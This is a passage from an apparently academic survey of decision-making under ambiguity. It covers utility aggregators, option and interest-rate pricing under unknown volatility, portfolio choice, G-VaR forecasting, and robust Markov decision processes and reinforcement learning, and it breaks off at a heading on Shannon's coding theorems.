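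Epstein and Ji's existence theorem requires the aggregator to be Lipschitz in V, which excludes many versions of a popular form of utility named after Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin. Its aggregator is

f(c, v) = [δ/(1 − 1/ψ)] (1 − γ)v [(c/((1 − γ)v)^{1/(1−γ)})^{1−1/ψ} − 1].

Here δ is the rate of time preference and γ is now relative risk aversion. The parameter ψ measures how willing a person is to shift consumption between dates. The slope of this aggregator in v can be unbounded.

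Tang (2025), in *Stochastic recursive optimal control problem with monotonicity conditions under G-framework*, replaces the Lipschitz condition with a weaker one. For some constant m,

(v − v′)(f(c, v) − f(c, v′)) ≤ m(v − v′)².

This limits how fast f can rise with v but not how fast it can fall. Tang approximates such an aggregator by Lipschitz ones and shows that the solutions converge. The investor can then find the best plan by working backwards, and the value of her problem is the unique viscosity solution of a nonlinear differential equation. For Epstein–Zin utility, Tang applies the result to suitably adjusted aggregators when γ and ψ are both above 1 or both below 1.

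The extension covers unknown volatility but not unknown drift. In Tang's example the investor also minimises her utility, which Tang defends by saying that one can view utility as a loss. A cautious investor should maximise her lowest utility. Changing the sign of both the utility and the aggregator turns one problem into the other, and the weaker condition on f still holds, but Tang does not work out the cautious investor's problem.

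## Asset prices, hedging and portfolios under unknown volatility

When volatility is unknown, a dealer usually can't reproduce an option's payoff exactly, so the cost of hedging sets only an upper and a lower bound on the option's price. To predict a price within that range, economists need a model of investors' preferences, such as Epstein and Ji's utility.

### Superhedging and subhedging

Suppose a share costs 100, the interest rate is zero, and tomorrow the share will be at 110 or 90. A call with a strike of 100 pays 10 if the share rises and nothing if it falls. A dealer who sells the call for 5 can borrow 45 and buy half a share. After repaying the loan, she has 55 − 45 = 10 if the share rises and 45 − 45 = 0 if it falls, which is exactly what she owes the buyer. The call is worth 5 whether the probability of a rise is 0.4 or 0.6.

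Now suppose the share might instead move by only 6, to 106 or 94. If the dealer starts with 5 and holds half a share, she still breaks even after a large move and has 2 left over after a small one. Any less might not be enough, so 5 is the superhedging price, the least money a seller needs to be certain of meeting her obligation. The subhedging price is the most a buyer can pay without risk of loss. Here it is 3, because a buyer who pays 3 and sells half a share short breaks even after a small move and gains 2 after a large one.

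The same thing happens in continuous time. Epstein and Ji use Girsanov's theorem to explain why ambiguity about drift does not matter to the dealer. Under any alternative drift, one can rewrite the share price in terms of a new Brownian motion. Her wealth then follows the same equation, so she uses the same hedge at the same cost. One cannot rewrite the price this way when the volatility changes.

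With volatility between 15 and 25 percent, the earlier bounds for a one-year call, 5.98 and 9.95, differ by about half the call's price at 20 percent volatility. The interval is even wider relative to the price for options that will probably expire worthless. With a strike of 130 instead of 100, the bounds are 0.28 and 2.15, so the highest price is nearly eight times the lowest.

### One state-price process for all the priors

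A state price is a weight that turns expected payoffs into market prices. If the share moves by 10 and rises with probability 0.6, the call's expected payoff is 6 but its price is 5. Weighting money received after a rise by 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and money received after a fall by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 gives the market price, since 0.6 × 0.83 × 10 = 5. If the share moves by 6 and rises with probability 0.55, the weights are 0.91 and 1.11, and the call is worth 3.

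The observed size of the move determines which pair of weights to use, so a single list of four weights, one for each final price, works under both priors. The highest and lowest expected values of the weighted payoff are 5 and 3, and these are the two hedging prices.

Epstein and Ji prove that this is true in general when only volatility is ambiguous. Let the safe interest rate be r_t and let the share's return over a short time be b_t dt + s_t dB_t, where B is a G-Brownian motion. Write v_t for the rate at which the quadratic variation of B is growing, and let η_t = (b_t − r_t)/s_t. The state-price process is

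π_t = exp(−∫_0^t r_u du − ∫_0^t (η_u/v_u) dB_u − ½∫_0^t (η_u²/v_u) du).

The first term discounts for time. The other two form a Girsanov weight that removes the share's excess return over the safe rate. One can calculate v from the path, so the formula gives the right weight under every prior. For a payoff X at date T,

superhedging price = Ê[π_T X], and subhedging price = −Ê[−π_T X].

The two ends of the interval are equal when a trading strategy can reproduce X exactly, because π_T X then has the same expected value under every prior. Widening the range of volatilities can widen the interval but cannot narrow it.

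The theorem requires η/v to be regular enough for the theory's stochastic integrals. It is if the excess return is proportional to the variance, such as 2.25 percent a year when volatility is 15 percent and 6.25 percent when it is 25 percent. It is not if the excess return is 4 percent at every volatility, because η/v then varies with the current volatility, which is not quasi-continuous. In Epstein and Ji's example of a call, the excess return is proportional to the variance.

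Vorbrink had obtained similar bounds by assuming that the share's expected return equals the interest rate, which makes η zero, so that the state price only discounts for time. Epstein and Ji call this a strong assumption, but Vorbrink examines more closely which prices allow arbitrage. Vorbrink defines an arbitrage as a strategy that costs nothing, never loses under any prior, and has a chance of profit under at least one. Under this definition, every price strictly between the bounds excludes arbitrage, but the bounds themselves allow it. A dealer who sells the call in the first example for 5 cannot lose, and she gains 2 if the move is small. If the definition required a chance of profit under every prior, the bounds would also exclude arbitrage.

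Burzoni, Riedel and Soner (2021), in *Viability and Arbitrage under Knightian Uncertainty*, start without probabilities and assume only that market participants share a common ordering of payoffs. They prove that prices are economically viable exactly when they allow no arbitrage, and they characterise such prices with sublinear expectations.

### Interest-rate contracts

In *Pricing Interest Rate Derivatives under Volatility Uncertainty*, Hölzermann (2020) works out which bond market contracts still have a single price when volatility is unknown and which do not. In the model, a G-Brownian motion drives forward rates, the rates that one can fix today for borrowing at a later date. Hölzermann had already introduced unknown volatility into standard interest rate models in *The Hull-White Model under Volatility Uncertainty* (2018) and *Term Structure Modeling under Volatility Uncertainty* (2019).

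In such models, forward rates must drift by an amount that depends on their volatility, or traders could profit without risk by combining bonds of different maturities. When volatility is unknown, the drift has to follow the realised quadratic variation. If the forward rate for date T has exposure β_t(T) to B, it must satisfy

df_t(T) = β_t(T) dB_t + β_t(T) (∫_t^T β_t(s) ds) d⟨B⟩_t.

With a known volatility of 1, d⟨B⟩_t is simply dt, and this is the classical condition.

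An interest-rate swap exchanges a floating rate for a fixed one. Suppose that a bond paying 1 after one year costs 0.96 and a bond paying 1 after two years costs 0.92. An investor wants to receive the floating interest L on a loan of 1 for the second year. She buys the one-year bond and sells the two-year bond short, at a net cost of 0.04. After one year she receives 1 and lends it, and after two years she has 1 + L and owes 1. The floating payment is therefore worth 0.04 today at any volatility, and the fair fixed rate is 0.04/0.92 = 4.35 percent. Hölzermann proves that coupon bonds, floating-rate notes and ordinary swaps each have a single price, which is the same as in the classical theory.

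A cap is an option that pays any excess of the floating rate over a fixed rate, so it has a range of prices. The bounds are the classical prices at the lowest and highest volatility. Suppose the floating rate L is roughly normal, with a standard deviation between 0.5 and 1 percentage point. A cap at 4.35 percent for the second year then costs between about 0.18 and 0.37 percent of the loan. Floors, which pay when the rate is low, and swaptions, which are options to enter a swap, also have price ranges.

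An in-arrears swap pays L as soon as the rate is known instead of a year later. This makes its price ambiguous, because the holder can invest the payment for the year and end up with L + L², and the expected value of L² depends on volatility. With the same numbers, the range of fair fixed rates is only 0.007 percentage points wide.

Because upper expectations are not additive, one usually can't price a contract's payments separately and add up the results. Hölzermann prices such contracts by working backwards from the last payment. Caps are an exception, since every payment is worth the most at the highest volatility.

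Hölzermann compares the model with a 2002 study by Pierre Collin-Dufresne and Robert Goldstein, who found that some factors move the prices of caps and floors without affecting swap rates. Many traditional models rule this out because they allow a trader to hedge a cap with bonds. In Hölzermann's model, the volatility bounds affect the prices of caps but not those of bonds or swaps, as in the data. The agreement is only qualitative, and other economists have matched the finding with models in which volatility is random but its probabilities are known.

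Hölzermann also suggests choosing the volatility bounds so that a contract's highest and lowest values match the prices at which dealers sell and buy it. One could then use those bounds to price other contracts. The gap between these prices also covers dealers' costs and profits, so bounds obtained this way would probably overstate the ambiguity.

### Prices in a representative-agent economy

Epstein and Ji narrow the interval to a single price by modelling the whole market as one investor. She receives a random consumption stream e and may trade securities, but in equilibrium she must be willing to consume e at the prevailing prices. Because her utility is dynamically consistent only in the weak sense, this condition must hold both today and after every history that some prior allows.

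With ordinary discounted utility, it is sufficient that the state price equals her discounted marginal utility relative to today's:

π_t = exp(−βt) u′(e_t)/u′(e_0).

If the growth of consumption has exposure s^e to B and the share has exposure s, this implies

b_t − r_t = R s_t s^e_t v_t,

where R is her relative risk aversion. In the classical consumption capital asset pricing model, a share's excess return is R times the covariance of its return with consumption growth. The equation here has the same form, but the covariance is unknown in advance because v is. Epstein and Ji also give a weaker sufficient condition, under which the equation has to hold, after each history, only under the prior that is worst from then on. In their main example, where log consumption has no drift and R is above 1, that prior puts v at its upper bound.

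Ambiguity about volatility does little to explain the high average return on shares. In the example for Chen and Epstein's model, the risk premium was 0.8 percent a year, and unknown drift added a separate term of 6 percentage points. If consumption and the share could each be a quarter more or less volatile, the risk premium would rise only to 0.8 × 1.25² = 1.25 percent, because ambiguity about volatility multiplies a premium that is already small.

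The effect on options is larger. Suppose volatility is between 15 and 25 percent and the traded asset is a claim to consumption. The investor with R above 1 values everything under the prior with a constant volatility of 25 percent, so every option on the claim has its Black–Scholes price at 25 percent, and its implied volatility is at least as high as any volatility that could occur. Epstein and Ji offer this as an explanation for the well-documented tendency of implied volatility to exceed realised volatility.

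The explanation is incomplete. For an investor with R below 1, the worst volatility is the lowest, which reverses the prediction. The model also gives options with different strikes the same implied volatility, although in practice implied volatility varies with the strike. In the model, realised volatility can never exceed implied volatility, but in a crash it often does. As with drift, an investor who was certain that volatility would be 25 percent would accept the same prices.

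Epstein and Ji did not test the pricing equation on data. They describe its empirical content as an open question and, more broadly, ask whether ambiguity about volatility matters empirically. Their equilibrium also has no ambiguity about drift, because the mathematics they needed was available only for G-Brownian motion.

### When prices are nonlinear expectations

Epstein and Ji's equilibrium prices are additive, so two payoffs together cost the sum of their separate prices. Beissner and Riedel (2019), in *Equilibria under Knightian Price Uncertainty*, study markets in which this fails. People trade at one date and consume at the next, in one of finitely many states. Someone with endowment e can afford a consumption plan c if

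Ê[ψ(c − e)] ≤ 0,

where ψ is the price of the good in each state. The plan must therefore be affordable under every prior. Beissner and Riedel imagine a cautious market maker who charges the highest expected value over a set of priors known to everyone.

Beissner and Riedel prove that an equilibrium exists under weak conditions on preferences. The usual proof uses an imaginary auctioneer who sets prices to maximise the value of excess demand, and they add a second who picks the prior.

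An ordinary equilibrium, with additive prices, remains an equilibrium in such a market if and only if the value of each person's net trade has the same expectation under every prior. If total endowment is the same in every state and everyone is averse to uncertainty, an ordinary equilibrium insures everyone completely, but this condition fails for almost all distributions of the endowments. Beissner and Riedel prove that the new equilibria are almost always inefficient in this case. They are still efficient in a limited sense, because no reallocation that uses only trades with an unambiguous expected value can make everyone better off.

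Beissner and Riedel claim that the slightest ambiguity about prices can stop all trade. Their example has two people and two states. One person has 1/3 in the first state and 2/3 in the second, and the other has the reverse. The probability of the first state is between 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε. When ε is zero, the two people insure each other and each consumes 1/2 for certain. When ε is positive, Beissner and Riedel argue that nobody trades, because each person's trade is the exact opposite of the other's and both trades cost zero. The trade's value must then have zero expectation under every prior, which is possible only if the trade is zero.

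The argument assumes that purchases equal sales, but their definition of equilibrium allows some of the good to go unused. If ψ is 1 in both states, each person's best affordable plan is to consume 1/2 − ε/3 in both states. With ε = 0.01, each consumes 0.4967, and 0.0067 is left over in each state as the market maker's margin. This allocation meets their definition, and it approaches full insurance as ε shrinks. If both people are maxmin choosers with the same set of priors, as in the example, there are also no prices at which both would choose not to trade.

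In an earlier version, Beißner and Riedel (2016), *Knight-Walras Equilibria*, the proof that nothing is left over is based on the fact that people always want more. That reasoning is valid for additive prices, but with upper expectations two trades can each have zero value while the value of their sum is negative. In this example, a little ambiguity therefore works like a small transaction cost and does not stop trade.

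*Non-Implementability of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria by Continuous Trading under Knightian Uncertainty* (2014) considers additive prices in a market with a set of priors. Equilibria exist, but their prices are not unique, because different priors in the set can be used to value payoffs.

With more than two dates, the way people update their priors also affects the outcome. Beissner and Zierhut (2019), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, study people who cannot rank some pairs of plans because each person has several priors that rank them differently. They may abandon their initial trading plans when news arrives, and the resulting equilibrium can be inefficient even if they can trade every risk.

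### How much to invest in shares

Lin and Riedel (2014), in *Optimal consumption and portfolio choice with ambiguity*, solve the problem of a maxmin investor who divides her wealth between a safe asset and a share. The share's expected return μ and its volatility σ each lie in a known interval and can vary independently. Since she is averse to risk, the highest volatility is the worst for any position. The worst expected return is the lowest one if she owns the share and the highest one if she has sold it short. The best fraction of wealth to invest is

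(μ_min − r)/(Rσ²_max) if μ_min is above the interest rate r,

and zero if r lies between μ_min and μ_max. If even μ_max is below r, she sells the share short, and μ_max replaces μ_min in the formula. In general, R is the risk aversion of her value function, which can depend on her wealth and the date. With R = 2 and the returns from Chen and Epstein's example, she invests the following fractions.

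| Expected return above the safe rate | Volatility 20% | Volatility 15% to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 100% | 64% |
| 2% to 14% | 25% | 16% |

Unknown volatility makes an investor hold less of a stock, but only ambiguity about its expected return can lead her to avoid it altogether.

When the interest rate is ambiguous, Lin and Riedel find that the investor may put all her wealth in the share and neither save nor borrow. Suppose R = 1, the highest volatility is 20 percent and the lowest expected return on the share is 5 percent. If the interest rate were known to be 0, she would borrow and invest 125 percent of her wealth. If it were known to be 3 percent, she would invest 50 percent and save the rest. If it could be anything between 0 and 3 percent, she fears earning nothing on savings and paying 3 percent on loans, so she neither saves nor borrows.

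Lin and Riedel say that investors behaved like this after the 2008 financial crisis. But the investor in their model can change her portfolio at any moment, so her uncertainty must be about the rate she will earn in the next instant, which a real investor can usually look up.

Hölzermann (2023), in *Optimal Investment with Stochastic Interest Rates and Ambiguity*, adds long-term bonds and uses data to set the bounds. The safe rate varies randomly, and the investor is unsure of the extra returns on bonds and shares, their volatilities and the correlation between them. Her best portfolio combines a speculative part, which depends on the worst-case returns, volatilities and correlation, with a protective part, which guards against falling interest rates and is not affected by ambiguity. If the bond matures on the date when she needs the money, the protective part is (R − 1)/R of her wealth,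 or 75 percent when R = 4.

Ambiguity aversion therefore differs from extra risk aversion. A higher R also shrinks the speculative part, but it increases the protective holding of bonds.

Hölzermann estimates each parameter over a moving window of past data and takes the lowest and highest estimates as the bounds. An investor who ignores ambiguity borrows heavily to invest, while an ambiguity-averse investor borrows much less and changes her portfolio over time in a way closer to ordinary financial advice. The size of the effect depends partly on the length of the window, because shorter windows give noisier estimates, whose extremes lie further apart even if the true parameters never change.

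Kostopoulos and co-authors found that ambiguity about volatility affects investors' behavior, and Hölzermann cites this as evidence that the doubts in such models are real. The finding supports including unknown volatility in a model of portfolio choice, but it does not establish that investors follow the maxmin rule.

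## Statistics, control and machine learning

Every application in the last section requires someone to choose bounds on a drift, a volatility or an interest rate. Hölzermann took the lowest and highest estimates from a moving window of past data. Peng's limit theorems give a reason for using bounds like these, and statisticians have based forecasts on the theorems. Engineers who design controllers and learning algorithms rely more on a different part of the theory. Their agents make long series of decisions, so the engineers need to know which kinds of ambiguity still allow planning by working backwards.

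### Averages that need not settle

By the classical law of large numbers, the average of many independent draws from one distribution approaches its mean. For the version under a sublinear expectation, suppose that the draws X₁, X₂, … all have the same range of possible distributions and that each is independent from the earlier ones, in Peng's directional sense. Let μ_min = −Ê[−X₁] and μ_max = Ê[X₁] be the lowest and highest means. Peng proved that, for every suitable function φ,

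Ê[φ((X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n)] → max { φ(μ) : μ_min ≤ μ ≤ μ_max }.

In the limit, the average is maximally distributed, meaning the decision maker knows only that it lies in the interval of possible means. This is because the next draw can have any mean in the interval whatever has happened so far, so for every point in the interval there is a prior under which the average converges to that point.

The average need not converge at all. *Revisiting Shannon's Source Coding Theorem with Distributional Uncertainty under the Nonlinear Expectation* (Lang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a strong version of the law. Under this version, for every point in the interval, the highest probability that the average returns arbitrarily close to that point again and again is 1. Epstein and Schneider's decision maker had beliefs of this kind about the proportion of heads in a series of unrelated coins.

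For the central limit theorem, suppose that the mean is known to be 0 and the variance lies between σ²_min and σ²_max. Then

Ê[φ((X₁ + … + Xₙ)/√n)] → u(1, 0),

where u solves the G-heat equation that starts from φ. So the scaled sum is G-normal in the limit. The intuition is that the variance of each draw can depend on the sum so far, just as the volatility of a G-Brownian motion can depend on its path. In Epstein and Ji's urns, each draw counts as 1, 0 or −1, and its expected square is between 0.8 and 1. The highest probability that the sum of many draws is positive approaches 1/(1 + √0.8) = 0.528, although every urn is symmetric.

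*Limit theorems under nonlinear expectations dominated by sublinear expectations* (Li and Hu, 2025) extends these results to valuations that are not sublinear, such as the highest expected value after subtracting a penalty for each prior. In a direct extension, each draw contributes only about 1/n to the total while the penalty for distorting it stays the same, so only priors without a penalty matter in the limit and the valuation becomes sublinear again. Li and Hu let the valuation of a single draw change with n, so their limits can keep the penalties.

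Akhmiarova and Veretennikov (2025), in *On nonlinear weak law of large numbers*, drop the requirement that the draws have a mean. They conclude that the average stays between two bounds that may move as n grows. However, their definition of independence requires Ê[φ₁(X₁)φ₂(X₂)] = Ê[φ₁(X₁)]Ê[φ₂(X₂)] for all suitable functions φ₁ and φ₂. Setting φ₁ to −1 gives Ê[−φ₂(X₂)] = −Ê[φ₂(X₂)], so the distribution of X₂ is not ambiguous. As stated, the theorem therefore covers only cases where the two bounds coincide.

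### Estimating the bounds

The law of large numbers is the basis for a method of estimating μ_min and μ_max, which Peng and Yang (2020) call the max-mean method in *Distributional uncertainty of the financial time series measured by G-expectation*. The method divides the data into groups of consecutive observations, averages each group, and takes the smallest and largest averages as the estimates. If the groups are long, each average is approximately maximally distributed, and Hanqing Jin and Peng showed that the largest average is then the largest unbiased estimate of μ_max. Applying the method to squared deviations from the mean gives bounds on the variance.

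The estimate is unbiased in a weaker sense than usual, namely that its highest expected value over all the priors equals μ_max. Under a prior that keeps the mean in the middle of the interval, the estimate will fall below μ_max however much data there is, because the data carry no information about values the mean never takes.

Short groups cause the opposite error. A variance estimated from 75 normally distributed returns has a standard error of 16 percent of the true variance, so the smallest and largest estimates will differ even if volatility never changes.

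The method also assumes that the observations are independent and identically distributed in Peng's sense. Peng and Yang defend this assumption with a theorem that, for any bounded sequence, one can enlarge the set of priors until the assumption holds. But one can always do this by letting every observation take any value in its range, which makes the set useless for forecasting.

### G-VaR

A bank's value-at-risk at the 1 percent level is the loss that its position should exceed on only one day in 100. Calculating it requires a distribution for tomorrow's return. Peng, Yang and Yao (2018), in *Improving Value-at-Risk prediction under model uncertainty*, replace the single distribution with the G-normal one and use the highest probability of a large loss. For a small probability α, the resulting forecast, called G-VaR, has an explicit formula:

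G-VaR = −σ_max Φ⁻¹(α(σ_max + σ_min)/(2σ_max)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If daily volatility is between 0.5 and 1.5 percent and α is 1 percent, G-VaR is a loss of 3.71 percent. With a constant volatility of 1.5 percent the figure would be 3.49. The worst case is worse than constant high volatility because volatility can stay high until the loss reaches the threshold and then fall, which keeps the price down.

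Peng and colleagues tested the forecast on the NASDAQ Composite from 1971 to 2001 and the S&P 500 from 2000 to 2018. They first removed the part of each return that the previous day's return predicts. They then took the last 250, 500 or 1,000 days, calculated the variance over every shorter run of days within that period, and used the lowest and highest variances as bounds. They compared the forecast with three versions of GARCH, a standard model in which today's variance depends on recent variances and squared returns. One version used normally distributed shocks, one used a skewed distribution with fatter tails, and one added a separate model of extreme losses.

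The test compared how often losses exceeded the forecast with the target rate. On the NASDAQ data with 1,000 days of history, G-VaR came closer to that rate than the other three models at the 1, 2.5 and 5 percent levels, while the four models' average forecasts were similar. On the S&P 500, G-VaR performed better than the other models in nearly every comparison.

These comparisons favour G-VaR, because Peng and colleagues chose the length of the shorter run to make the rate of excess losses over the series match the target, then scored the models by how closely they matched it. They did not adjust the GARCH models in this way. A fairer test would choose the length using an early part of the series and count excess losses only in the rest.

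The chosen lengths, in days, also raise doubts about how much the ambiguity contributes.

| Target rate of excess losses | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ, 1,000 days of history | – | – | 350 | 650 | 900 |
| S&P 500, 500 days of history | 70 | 110 | 120 | 250 | 480 |

At the 5 percent level, any two 900-day windows within the same 1,000 days share at least 800 days. The lowest and highest variances are then nearly equal, and the forecast is close to one from an ordinary normal distribution. The window length also changes with the target loss level, so the same day's return has a wide range of volatilities at one level and a narrow range at another. Peng and colleagues answer that rarer losses involve greater volatility. In the theory, however, the set of priors describes the return and should not depend on the loss level. For the CSI 300, an index of Chinese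 shares, they found no window length that worked.

Peng and Yang later tried much shorter windows of 5 to 15 days. The results were poor until they used a simple regression to predict each day's mean, lowest variance and highest variance, each from its value the day before, and put the predictions into the formula. They report excellent results for the S&P 500 with this version.

Consistency over time matters little in this application because no plan connects one day's forecast to the next. The formula does require a rectangular set, since it assumes that volatility can change during the day.

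### Predicting futures prices

Ying Peng, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Prediction of high-frequency futures return directions based on the mean uncertainty classification*, use an ambiguous mean to predict sharp price moves a few seconds ahead. They studied the 15 Chinese futures products with the highest turnover, including gold, copper and corn, over 18 trading days in October 2024. They calculated 32 predictors from 25 seconds of trades and orders. In two separate tasks, they predicted whether the average return over the next 5 seconds would be in the top 5 percent and whether it would be in the bottom 5 percent. They trained each model on two days, tested it on the third, and then moved the three-day window forward by a day.

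Ordinary logistic regression handles such rare events poorly. It turns the predictors into a score z and estimates the probability of a rise as 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This estimate almost never exceeds one half, so the model almost never predicts a rise. Following a method of Ji and co-authors, Ying Peng and colleagues add an error to the score whose mean can lie anywhere between two bounds. The highest probability of a rise is then 1/(1 + e^(−z−m)), where m is the upper bound, and they predict a rise when this probability exceeds one half.

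They estimate m with a version of the max-mean method. For each run of N consecutive observations, they compare the actual share of rises with the average predicted probability. They set m so that the largest excess of the actual share over the average prediction is zero. The model therefore allows for the run in which rises were most surprisingly frequent. They apply the same method to a support vector machine (SVM), which scores an observation by its distance from a curved boundary.

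The comparison included the ordinary models and two standard remedies for class imbalance, one that creates artificial examples of the rare class and one that discards examples of the common class. The table gives the balanced accuracy for rises, which is the average of the share of rises and the share of non-rises that a model classifies correctly, and is 0.5 for guessing.

| | Gold | Tin | Zinc | Steel bar |
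|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, best rival | 0.576 | 0.574 | 0.577 | 0.609 |
| Logistic regression, ambiguous mean | 0.577 | 0.609 | 0.622 | 0.640 |
| SVM, best rival | 0.551 | 0.537 | 0.582 | 0.551 |
| SVM, ambiguous mean | 0.571 | 0.523 | 0.595 | 0.538 |

The new methods find many more of the rises, partly because they predict rises more often. For tin, the SVM with an ambiguous mean found 87 percent of the rises, but its balanced accuracy of 0.523 implies that it also predicted a rise in about 82 percent of the cases without one.

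Adding m to the score is the same as lowering the cutoff for an ordinary model. With m = 3, for example, the rule predicts a rise whenever the ordinary probability exceeds 4.7 percent. The natural comparison is therefore with an ordinary model that has a well-chosen cutoff, but the comparison methods did not include one.

Ying Peng and colleagues also calculated the return from buying before each predicted rise. Both new methods earned more per trade than their rivals on 80 percent of the products. For bets on falls, the logistic regression method did so on 80 percent of products and the SVM method on 67 percent. But the highest average return per trade was about 0.012 percent. The calculation deducts no fees and measures returns from the midpoint between the buying and selling prices, although a buyer normally pays more. Each trade lasts five seconds and does not depend on later choices,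 so this test does not involve consistency over time either.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Consistency matters to an agent that must plan many steps ahead. Engineers usually describe its problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in one of finitely many states s, takes an action a, moves to a state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a, and collects a reward r(s, a, s′). It maximises the expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1.

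In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published theories of how to plan when the transition probabilities are unknown. For each state and action there is a set P(s, a) of possible probabilities for the next state. The value v of the best policy satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)[r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)].

One can solve the equation by starting with any guess for v, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls to a hundredth of its original size within 44 rounds.

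The equation lets an imaginary opponent, usually called nature, choose the probabilities separately for every state and action. The equation is correct only if every combination of these choices is possible. Engineers call this condition (s, a)-rectangularity, and it is Epstein and Schneider's rectangularity applied to states and actions.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* has a simple example of how much this can lower the value of a problem. From the start, action 1 leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad one otherwise, and action 2 has the opposite chances. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives nothing, and both lead back to the start. Suppose p is between 0.3 and 0.7. If nature can choose a different p for each action, the worst-case chance of reaching the good state is 0.3 whatever the agent does, and with γ = 0.9 the problem has a value of 1.42. But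 if p is the same for both actions, the agent can toss a fair coin between them and reach the good state half the time for every p, which raises the value to 2.37. The coin toss is a hedge, as it was for the person choosing between bets on blue and green.

A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, allows this. Nature still chooses separately for each state but must choose for all the actions in that state together. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* compares the two conditions to games. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, nature moves after seeing the action, and under s-rectangularity, nature and the decision maker move at the same time. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) describes another relaxation, r-rectangularity, in which every set of transition probabilities is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions that vary separately. Neither relaxation includes the other, and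 backward methods still work efficiently for both.

Without any such condition, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* notes that even approximating the worst case is NP-hard.

A logic puzzle shows why. Suppose there are unknown numbers x₁, x₂, … between 0 and 1, and a long list of conditions such as "x₁ is 1, or x₂ is 0, or x₅ is 1". The process jumps to a random condition and tests its three parts in turn. In this example, the parts pass with probabilities x₁, 1 − x₂ and x₅. The agent gets 0 if any part passes and 1 otherwise. In the worst case, each number is 0 or 1, chosen to satisfy as many conditions as possible. Finding these values is a famously hard problem because the same number appears in many states. If it could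 take a different value in each state, every test could pass.

### Robust reinforcement learning in 2026

In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know the transition probabilities and improves its policy through experience. In a common robust version, it estimates a reference model, allows the probabilities for each state and action to differ from the estimate by a limited amount, and plans for the worst case. If relative entropy measures the difference, this method resembles Epstein and Schneider's proposal to limit it separately at each step.

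*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports that much of the theory and many applications still assume (s, a)-rectangularity. The main drawback of this assumption is that it makes policies too cautious. According to *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), weaker conditions restrict nature more and give less cautious policies, but make the problems harder to solve.

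*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising worst-case regret is NP-hard even when the uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular. Regret compares a policy with what another policy would have earned under the same transition probabilities. The probabilities in one state therefore affect both sides of the comparison, so the problem no longer splits into separate parts.

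AI systems have started to contribute to this theory. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Julien Grand-Clément, credits ChatGPT with finding the NP-hardness proofs for two of its propositions.

### Learning when to stop

Most work on robust reinforcement learning divides time into steps, and Ye and colleagues describe the continuous-time case as less explored. They study an agent that chooses when to stop, like the holder of an American option, who can exercise it at any time. The agent learns a reference model but doubts its drift, so it values each stopping rule by a worst-case g-expectation. Because of the tower property, the agent can compare the reward for stopping now with the value of waiting.

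A learning agent also needs to try different actions. Ye and colleagues therefore replace the decision to stop with a number π between 0 and 1 that controls how likely the agent is to stop in the next instant, and they add a bonus for randomness. The best choice is

π = 1/(1 + exp(−(N/λ)(R − V))),

where R is the reward for stopping now and V is the agent's current value for the problem. The parameter λ sets the size of the bonus, and N sets the maximum rate of stopping. If N/λ = 10, then π is 0.12 when stopping would earn 0.2 less than V and 0.73 when it would earn 0.1 more. As N grows and λ shrinks, the rule approaches a sharp one. Ye and colleagues prove that a stopping time based on π then converges to the best stopping time for the original problem.

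The algorithm has two steps, which it repeats:

1. Calculate V for the current π, by training neural networks to solve the corresponding differential equation over short time intervals. The adjustment for ambiguity depends on volatility, which the algorithm estimates from the squared changes in the observed path.
2. Put the new V into the formula for π.

Ye and colleagues prove that the values and rules converge. They test the algorithm on numerical examples from option pricing: an American put and call on one asset, a put on a basket of assets, and a call on a geometric average of several assets. In the put problems, they check that the rule improves and converges under several degrees of ambiguity. In the single-asset call problem, they examine how well the rule performs when the dividend rate differs from the one assumed. These tests show that the method works on problems with a known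 structure, but they don't show how to choose the degree of ambiguity in practice.

### Control when volatility is unknown

Li, Fei and Fei (2025), in *Randomized Optimal Control Problem via Reinforcement Learning under Knightian Uncertainty*, study an agent that controls a state driven by G-Brownian motion. The agent maximises its lowest expected reward plus a bonus for randomness. To describe the effect of drawing actions at random, they average over many imagined repetitions. The classical law of large numbers does not apply, so they use the strong law for sublinear expectations. They then derive the continuous-time counterpart of the robust Bellman equation, in which the function G replaces the usual volatility term.

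They solve it when the state responds linearly to the action and the reward is quadratic. The best random policy is then a normal distribution whose variance depends on the volatility bounds, so the amount of exploration varies with the degree of ambiguity. But the reward lost by exploring depends only on the agent's own parameters. Li and colleagues propose estimating the bounds by the max-mean method.

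In this case, the ambiguity may affect behaviour less than it seems to. With the usual cost functions, the value is a concave function of the state, so high volatility is always the worst case. The agent then acts as if volatility were known to be at its upper bound, and the lower bound has no effect. Li and colleagues prove theorems but do not test an algorithm.

Zhao and Hu (2026), in *Optimal control problems of Stochastic Volterra integral equations under Volatility Ambiguity*, study systems with memory, in which the effect of an action or a shock can last and change over time. For example, this month's sales may depend on advertising campaigns from throughout the past year. The current state does not summarise the past, so the agent cannot plan by working backwards from one state to the next.

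Zhao and Hu instead study how the highest expected cost changes when the agent alters its policy slightly. If the policy is optimal, no small change can lower this cost. They use the compactness of the set of priors to find a single prior under which this condition can be checked with classical equations. This gives a maximum principle, a condition that every optimal policy must satisfy. Under convexity assumptions, any policy that satisfies it is optimal. The result is also theoretical, and they give no algorithm.

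### Shannon's coding theorems

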